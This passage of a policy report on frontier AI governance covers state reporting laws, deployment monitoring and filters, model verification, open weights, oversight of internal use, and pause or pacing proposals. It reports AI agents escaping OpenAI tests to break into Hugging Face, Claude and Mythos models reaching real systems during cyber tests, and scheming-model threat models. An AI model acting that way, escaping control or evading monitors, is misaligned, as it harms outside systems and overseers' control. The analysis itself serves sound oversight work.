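Neither law lets the office that receives a report order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Attorney General can sue over a late or missing report, but a developer that promptly reports a catastrophe has met its reporting duty. New York's office has more room to expand its role because it can write rules that require further reporting. Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).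 Requiring safeguards may need a new law, since the Act's rule-making clause mentions reporting and publication but not technical safeguards.

New York is still building the institutions to administer its law. Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire in September. In November the office opened registration for large developers, and the Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

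### Checking customers and watching what they do

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Stopping misuse while it is happening requires monitoring the model in use, and for closed models the developer and its cloud hosts are best placed to do that. *Beyond Training*, which Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published in September 2026, examines twenty mechanisms for governing models in use. Six monitor use, seven help to verify records or claims about the model, and seven restrict what it can do. Ansari compared each mechanism with the published documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, but covered Bedrock in less depth.

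A customer check collects a name, payment details and sometimes an identity document, so that the provider can trace the account and close it if necessary. All four providers identify their customers in some way, but Ansari distinguishes this from the full "know your customer" checks that financial regulators require. OpenAI's paid usage tiers, for example, depend on how much a customer has spent, from $5 to $1,000, which reveals little about what the customer wants the model for. A user can also use someone else's identity or spread the work over many accounts. Many people use a model through another company's app, and the developer may then know only that company.

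Automated filters monitor queries and the model's answers, then block an answer, flag the account or do nothing. The four providers' filters differ. Amazon sells a configurable filter, Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, OpenAI offers a free moderation service that customers can call separately, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harm. A law that required only "output filtering" would therefore produce four different levels of protection, and a developer that builds on several providers would have to deal with the differences.

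Even a good filter flags far more harmless queries than dangerous ones, because very few users are dangerous. Suppose a provider handles a billion queries a day, of which 100 come from people planning an attack. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous queries and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 99 dangerous queries and about a million harmless ones. Reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless queries for each dangerous one. Running the flagged queries through a second, equally accurate filter would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 and still catch 98 of the dangerous queries, but only if the two filters made unrelated mistakes. In practice, both filters will often wrongly flag the same chemistry student's question.

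Some providers also expose part of a model's reasoning, which can reveal an attempt to trick it. Ansari rates this adequate only against users with low or moderate resources. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and someone who can retrain the model can make the reasoning harder to understand.

### Proving which model is running

After an evaluator has tested a model and found it safe enough, customers and regulators still have to trust that the developer is serving that model, not an updated version or one with weaker safeguards. Ansari describes several ways to prove that the model being served is the one that was tested.

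The most practical method uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware isolated from the rest of the machine. It produces a signed statement of the code it is running, which an outsider can compare with a record of the approved version. Google already rents out machines with this feature, but none of the four providers offers it through the interface that customers use to query models. Ansari estimates that adding it there could take two or three years.

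A zero-knowledge proof would reveal even less. The provider would attach a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer, and anyone could check it without seeing the weights. Researchers have done this for small models, but for frontier models the proofs take far too much time and computing power to be commercially viable. Ansari estimates that these proofs, along with hardware-backed certificates for individual answers, need roughly five to ten years of research.

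All these methods identify a model but do not show that it is safe. They would be useful only alongside an evaluation of the same version, and somebody would have to update the record whenever the developer changed the model.

### Available parts and working rules

Ansari rates how ready each of the twenty mechanisms is on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider has the commercial technology in production | 15 |
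| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing; five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | No production version exists | 1 |

The fifteen components in the top category include customer identification, usage records, output filters, rate limits and procedures for suspending access. Legislators would not have to wait for anyone to invent these. But the top rating means only that a component exists. One of the fifteen is the reporting of capability evaluations, for which the provider's tools produce a result but no independent proof that the result is genuine.

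A second rater independently scored the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. On the other two, the second rater was more cautious by a single step, and adopting those scores would reduce the fifteen to thirteen. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The unweighted figure was 0.53. Seven ratings are too few for either figure to be very precise. The check did not cover whom each mechanism can stop, which is the more important question.

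Ansari rates each of the twenty mechanisms against developers, deployers (the companies that serve a model to users), users, and people who fine-tune a model, at three levels of resources. Thirteen work adequately against users with few resources, six against those with moderate resources, and three against those with state-level resources. None works adequately against a deployer with state-level resources, because such a deployer can run the model on its own machines, where nobody else controls the logs or filters. The finding that fifteen mechanisms are ready therefore holds only if the deployer cooperates.

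To turn a component such as usage logging into a regulation, a legislature would have to specify which companies must keep logs, what the logs must contain, which patterns require action, who may inspect the logs, and what happens if they are missing or false. Installing logging software does not settle any of these questions. A rule that accepted a company's own logs without outside checks would work best on companies that would act responsibly without it.

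### How much privacy to give up

Records of conversations with an AI model can reveal a user's illness, legal problem or unpublished invention. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to surveilling communications, and finds it unresolved whether existing privacy laws allow monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement.

How long a provider keeps its records matters as much as who reads them. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and can approve customers for an arrangement that retains no data. A hospital has good reasons to want that, but it would leave investigators with no logs to search after an attack, or when they need to connect small, harmless-looking questions asked over several months.

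A compromise could limit the harm from false alarms. Automated filters could screen every query for a few catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, while human reviewers would see only what several filters had flagged. Providers could keep basic account records for longer than the content of conversations. The rules could require investigators to get a court order before linking a flagged conversation to a named person. This approach would miss some attackers, particularly patient ones, but broader monitoring would expose far more innocent people and tempt governments to use it to find critics. Monitoring is also harder to justify for ordinary crimes, because the police can investigate them in other ways.

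Trusted hardware could ease the conflict between monitoring and privacy by running the filters where even the provider's staff cannot read the queries. Providers would first have to build this into their services, and governments would need legal rules for requiring it in a way that protects privacy.

### Restricting or withdrawing a closed model

If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the provider can slow an account's access, suspend the account, remove a feature or stop serving the model. Anthropic has published steps that range from slowing a customer's access to ending it. Providers also routinely retire old models, and OpenAI notifies customers beforehand. An emergency withdrawal would give customers little or no notice, and businesses that had built products on the model could suddenly lose a service. Keeping the previous version ready would reduce the disruption and make officials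 less reluctant to act.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 cut off American users as well as the foreign nationals it was aimed at. Companies can block a region fairly easily, but a customer's location does not establish nationality. Better customer checks might have allowed a narrower restriction, but every American user would then have had to prove citizenship to use Fable 5.

An official order to withdraw a model, such as one the European Commission can issue, works on a closed model because the provider controls the servers, but it does not affect copies that have already been stolen.

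### Open weights

Most of these tools stop working once an open-weight model is released. The developer can delete its download page, but people who already have the weights can keep running and sharing them. On a private computer, there is no account to suspend and no provider to keep logs. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its built-in refusals.

SB 53 counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so a covered developer that does this must still publish its report on the model and disclose incidents. But the reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model may never discover one. Cloud companies that host open models can still check and monitor their own customers, which helps with large models that few people can run at home.

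Open models are only months behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 will be available in a downloadable model by about the middle of 2027. Withdrawing the closed model would still allow time to repair vulnerable software, but half a year is short for preparing defences against a new biological threat.

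There is still a good case for openness. People who run a model themselves can keep their queries private and know exactly which version they are using. Researchers can examine the weights without a company's permission, and small firms can adapt a model without paying a competitor for access. Openness also protects customers from a sudden withdrawal like the one Fable 5's users experienced. A company outside the United States may see an open model as the safer choice because Washington cannot switch it off.

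Most of these benefits do not require the most dangerous capabilities. A government could therefore leave most open releases alone and delay only models that tests show could contribute to a catastrophe. Since nobody can correct a mistaken release, the standard for publishing such a model's weights should be stricter than for selling access to it. But one country's rule may have little effect when the leading open model comes from another. If the United States alone delayed such releases, American users could download a Chinese model instead.

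## Oversight of training and of models used inside the company

A release gate gives officials no say over a model until its developer wants to sell or publish it. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Much of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no pre-release test, however strict, would have applied to it.

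Testing can also cause harm. Capability tests often run with the safeguards off, so a model may be at its most dangerous while the company is testing it.

### Tests that reached real systems

At OpenAI, the warning signs began two months before the break-in. In May, agents in training runs started leaving one another unauthorised messages, and some agents reached the internet against the rules. An internal team saw part of this around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm during a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. It took the server offline, cut off the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July.

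Agents found another way out the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had got out and three days after that disclosure. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and published the news on 21 July.

OpenAI concluded that the agents were only trying to solve the test. It also found that the monitoring it uses for its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, which means the prototype had less supervision than the models OpenAI sells.

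The full scale emerged a month later from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

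Anthropic took much longer, about seven months, to find one of its own cases. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and staff found it in August only because they were collecting records that METR, an outside organisation, had requested. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

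Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin of Encode, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company told Congress that the misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained them, but later walked that back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

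Handing tests over to a public body, as several American bills would, does not by itself make them safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident after it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported this on 4 August and has since stopped giving models internet access by default.

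### What an overseer would need to see

Six mechanisms could give outsiders some control before a model is released. They differ in how much the overseer has to know and what it could stop.

| Mechanism | What the overseer must see | What it could stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a large training run | Planned compute, dates and safety plan | Nothing, unless the law adds a power to object | The EU requires notice within two weeks of a developer knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP |
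| Assessments during training | Tests of unfinished versions, training methods, logs of agents' actions | The next stage of training | Voluntary |
| Approval before internal use | Test results, planned permissions and safeguards | Use by staff or by other AI systems | Company policy; government tests in the draft SAFE AI Act |
| Security of weights | Security plans and the results of trial break-ins | Work on machines that fail | General duties in the EU; California enforces developers' own plans |
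| Whistleblower protection | Whatever employees report | Nothing directly | Limited protection in California |
| Embedded evaluators | Much of what an employee sees | Nothing at present | Voluntary |

Notice is the easiest to provide, because a developer has to reserve chips in advance and so knows roughly how much compute it will use. Officials can use it to decide when to pay attention, but not to predict what the model will be able to do.

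It is difficult to choose when to assess a model during training. If a rule required new tests each time total training compute doubled, a developer that had used 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training could use another 2 × 10²⁵ to train the model to work as an agent without triggering a test. That would add only 20% to the total, but it could change the model's behaviour a great deal. A sensible rule would add other triggers, such as the start of agent training or an unexplained security alarm.

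The overseer would also need access to training logs, not just test scores. The OpenAI agents that got out on 8 July had trained during the weeks when the unauthorised messages and internet access were available. Someone reading the logs in late May could have seen the habit forming, but would also have needed the authority to halt the run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would let the government block risky training, alongside limits on the speed of development.

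Approval before internal use would probably not have prevented the incidents of 2026, since they happened during the testing that comes before approval. Developers would also need rules for how to isolate the test environment, who watches it live, and who must stop the test when an alarm goes off. The OpenAI staff who let the June test continue had an alarm and an explanation for it, but apparently no rule that made stopping the default.

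California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. Calvin complains that the "frontier compliance framework" Anthropic added to its older safety policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his reply, Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility.

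Anthropic's June framework would require developers to have a security programme that covers weights, training machines and internal processes, with regular penetration tests. Developers would tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they had found and whether they had fixed them. Such programmes are usually designed to stop thieves and disloyal staff. In OpenAI's case, the intruder was a model that the company itself had put inside its network and given access to internal services.

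Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps, because employees may notice a problem that no scheduled test covers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks. SB 53 may not protect an engineer who just happens to notice a warning sign. Anthropic's framework would cover all employees and contractors who report in good faith, give them an anonymous internal channel and ban contracts that forbid reporting.

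### Apollo Research's case for governing internal use

Some of these ideas predate the incidents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the research group Apollo Research, was the first detailed proposal for governing internal deployment. Stix and colleagues expected the most capable models to appear inside companies first, and some never to be released. A developer whose models automate its research gets further ahead of its rivals, which gives it a reason to keep its best model to itself.

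They describe two threats. In one, a company unknowingly uses a "scheming" model, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, for AI research. The model helps build its successors, perhaps even replacing the safety researchers who might have caught it, and gains access to more and more resources while nobody notices.

The other threat could arise even if the models are obedient. A company's AI could speed up its own improvement so much that the company gains enormous power without the government or the public seeing it happen. Stix and colleagues fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

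They recommend five overlapping safeguards, on the principle that each will have holes:

1. Companies extend their safety policies to internal use, and test for scheming before staff start using a model.
2. Written rules determine who may use the model and for what, with wider access only for those who need it.
3. A team supervises internal use day to day, and a separate board oversees decisions to deploy.
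4. Companies give cleared staff and government agencies a description of the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards before internal use begins.
5. Companies and governments plan together for emergencies.

The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days inside a leading company before anybody understood what they were doing. But OpenAI traced their behaviour to the task they were working on, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The behaviour in these incidents was reckless, which is a serious problem, but it was not scheming. The power-concentration scenario remains a forecast, and by its nature outsiders would have little evidence of it in advance.

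The first safeguard also assumes that a company can test for scheming. A model that schemes well would try to pass such a test, so passing is weak evidence that a model isn't scheming.

### What METR has been able to establish

METR has tried harder than any other outside group to check what happens inside these companies [hmm].

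## Slowing or stopping development, including AI that builds AI

AI development moves so fast that outside evaluators have too little time to test models. Anthropic (2026) backed a long laboratory trial to get better evidence on the biological risks of its models, but found that more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. If those models also help build their successors, testing could fall further behind with each generation.

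Four designs for slowing development are under discussion. People often confuse them, because supporters of all four talk about "pausing" or "pacing".

| Design | Trigger | What someone has to measure | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's promise to pause | A model reaches a danger level before its safeguards are ready | The model's abilities, in the company's own tests | The company | The safeguards are ready, or the company rewrites its policy |
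| An agreed pace among companies | The companies reach an agreement | Still open | The companies jointly, with outsiders checking | Safety research has caught up |
| A legal waiting period | A developer finishes a much stronger model | The jump in ability, then the number of days | Legislators set the length and an agency can extend it | The time runs out |
| A ban above some level | A planned model would exceed the level | Capability or training compute | One government, or several by treaty | Somebody shows that such models can be safe |

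No American law yet requires any of these measures. Several companies have promised to pause, and Anthropic has begun its own short waiting period.

### What became of the companies' promises

Under a conditional promise, a company names in advance the abilities that worry it, tests for them, and stops if they appear before it has matching safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

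By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares them and lists eight with conditions for halting development and nine with conditions for halting deployment. The promises varied in strength. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its "critical" risk level and the company could not reduce the risk. OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models at its "critical" level. For models one level below, it required them mainly before release. Amazon and xAI promised only to hold back deployment.

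Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise on 24 February 2026 and gave several reasons. The danger levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a danger level would persuade governments to act, but Washington had become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

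Competition seems to have mattered most. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument has some force, because one company's pause achieves little if its rivals reach the same capability a few months later. But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

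The current policy still includes two promises to delay. Both depend on competitors and apply only to models that can automate AI research to a dramatic extent. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the case Anthropic used to justify the change. For that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

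The law does little to enforce pause promises. California can enforce one that a large developer includes in the safety framework SB 53 requires. But Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework in a separate document from this policy, so the state probably can't enforce the policy's remaining promises.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or postponed some AI development in 2026. OpenAI halted parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September it paused some training again after an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, according to Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). Security failures prompted both pauses, and neither depended on reaching a capability threshold. Anthropic later postponed the pre-training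 of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

### From an employees' letter to an agreed pace

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

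Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested a political reason. Companies might not want to invite a broader order when export controls had just kept Anthropic's strongest models off the market for several weeks, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

The letter describes a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) noted. Each company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but it gains by going faster whatever the others do. An agreement can change this only if the companies can detect cheating and the cheater loses more than it gains.

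The strongest call for such an agreement came from the sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California safety laws. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The sponsors wanted the companies to negotiate it jointly and third parties to be able to verify it. It would last until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. They did not see it as a substitute for legislation, but they expected AI to move faster than governments could.

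The one-page statement leaves most of the rule for the companies to decide. It specifies no pace, measurement or penalty, so on the 2023 scale of concreteness it is a goal with rough means. The condition for ending the slowdown is also hard to apply, since progress in safety and capability can't be measured in the same unit. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a more usable definition: controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. An agreement using that definition could at least specify a capability level and a date.

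Antitrust law is another obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The essay's first step is to have outside evaluators work inside each company, and Anthropic could take that step alone. Limits on the rate of progress would need the cooperation of the rest of the industry, and later of other countries.

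### A waiting period before AI builds the next AI

The proposal had become an outline for a federal law by 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay on the subject. The law would cover companies at or near the frontier. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release if it posed an "unacceptable risk". Capability thresholds would hold back models whose safety and security had not kept up with their abilities.

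The outline also differs from Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which contained language overriding state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits.

The most novel part is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, described by Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. After finishing a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work.

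A 60-day wait does not delay progress by 60 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose research with the new model would go *r* times as fast as with the old one, and the wait lasts *w* days. In that time the old model gets through work that the new one would finish in *w*/*r* days, so the developer loses

delay per model = *w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

If the new model speeds research up by 20%, a 60-day wait delays research by ten days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 30 days. The delay reaches 60 days only if research stops altogether without the new model.

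More elaborate models also produce modest estimates of the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used an AI Futures Project simulation of how AI progress accelerates once AI automates research. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay two earlier milestones, the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. The figures are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small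 improvement from January 2027.

Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The waiting period would provide only a fraction of that time, and the rest would have to come from the capability thresholds or a much longer wait. Anthropic's postponement of pre-training probably adds very little. In Lifland's modelling, a six-week delay, with all other research continuing, sets back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate.

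Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplied a 14-day wait by six more generations of Claude and got 84 extra days before AI takes over. This assumes that no research happens during the waits, so by the formula above, 84 days is the longest delay that a 14-day wait per generation could produce.

A waiting period could still be worth having if people used it for testing. Evaluators would have a fixed time to test the newest model before it was used to develop its successor, and the agency could extend the wait if they found a problem. Lorica, who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, calls short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. Other proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for its own research. Lorica doubts that customers would discover what a model might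 do with access to a laboratory's training systems. Such a rule would also push companies to release models they might otherwise withhold as too dangerous.

The rule's wording leaves loopholes. A developer could produce a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" better than the last. It could also describe work on a training pipeline as safety research, which would often be partly true because a tool that finds faults in training helps both the pipeline and safety research. The law would also need to define when training ends, since developers keep refining a model after pre-training. An inspector could check most of this if the company kept records of who used which model for what.

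### What counts as AI building AI

A waiting period restricts one new model at a time. A rule that took effect once AI was doing too much of a company's research would require a way to measure AI's share of that research.

Amodei describes a spectrum of AI involvement in building AI. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other, an AI would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI cannot yet do this but may soon be able to. The cases in between are harder to classify. Lorica asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline should count, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results.

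In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If a law required a company to get outside approval once AI led a quarter of its research, Anthropic would have crossed that threshold in August, but its lawyers could contest almost every part of the estimate.

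The share of work that Claude leads depends on how one counts it. If a team finishes 100 tasks, and Claude leads 26 that take an hour each while people lead 74 that take ten hours each, Claude has led 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. The share also depends on what counts as "led", because a company that wanted to stay under the limit could have an engineer approve each plan and record the work as human-led. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, which were also the systems being assessed. Measuring who writes the code gives a very different result. By Amodei's account, AI was already writing about 90% of Anthropic's code by early 2026.

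The share of the work done by AI also does not show whether progress is speeding up, which is what worries people. Anthropic's safety policy tries to define such a speed-up directly. Its threshold for automated research is crossed if either a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

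Doubling the pace of AI progress means making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power, used three times as efficiently, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold. Doubling the pace requires more than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the best sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. If AI doubled the speed of research while other sources of progress ran out, the overall pace could stay the same and not meet the threshold. The company reasons that a steady pace might well continue instead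 of accelerating. But its researchers would by then depend heavily on AI, which is dangerous in itself if the AI is untrustworthy.

METR has since published its own estimate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This estimate addresses only one of the two comparisons, though it seems close to the threshold. The public cannot check it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

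Even so, this evidence was better than what was available in the spring. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February risk report had based its claim that automated research posed little danger mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, partly because the sample was so small.

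*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes better indicators: how research spending divides between machines and people, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert the work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also wants more systematic data. Its *When AI Builds AI* says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Khan notes that OpenAI's June blueprint would assign the measuring to CAISI, the government's testing centre.

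For now, a figure like Anthropic's 26% justifies questions but not a halt. If the method of measurement stayed the same, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of it. A law could require every frontier developer to report such a figure and let outside evaluators re-rate a sample of the work. A sharp rise would then trigger an inspection. Stricter duties could depend on actions that leave a record, such as an AI starting a large training run or approving its successor's test results without the consent of a named person, because a company would find those actions harder to relabel than a percentage.

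### A ban above some level

Officials can ban AI above a set level of ability without measuring how AI builds AI, but they have to recognise that level before anyone reaches it. This is difficult because they cannot test a model that nobody is allowed to build. They have to predict its abilities from weaker models or use a substitute such as training compute.

They would also need a safety margin, and nobody knows how large it should be. Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. The company dropped the fixed number in October 2024 because evaluation methods were not good enough to justify a precise one.

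Proposals differ in how a ban would end. Under Amodei's capability thresholds, a developer could go ahead once its safety and security had improved enough. Lifland would prevent the development of "existentially dangerous" AIs until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. Under both proposals, somebody would have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Lifland argues that disputes over this are unavoidable while risk assessment is so immature, and prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Computing power would be easier to measure, but limiting it would slow useful research as well as dangerous research.

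### Whether to slow down at all

Supporters of a full pause think the proposed delays are far too short. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing.

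Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down helps little if the driver does not know where the edge is. On this view, a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop without waiting for negotiations or for its rivals, and its example might alert everyone else. But it is unclear how much the example would achieve, and if the rivals do not stop, the world loses a relatively careful developer and gains only a little time.

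Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would go without benefits such as new medicines. But he no longer thinks the current pace is safe, and cites the Hugging Face break-in. He warns that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also argues that extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when people first called for a pause, because that year's models were too weak to deceive or cheat in interesting ways. He compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

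Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make very capable AI safe. If it takes a year or two, the United States might do much of the work while it is still ahead. If it takes ten years, only an agreement with China would help. Neither has strong evidence, since nobody has done it before. Pausing needlessly for several years would mean large losses, not least for people with diseases that AI might help to cure. But if the pessimists are right, the harm from going too fast could be impossible to undo, so there is good reason to build the means of stopping before anyone is sure they are necessary. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They and their colleagues later proposed 23 "low-regret" policies.

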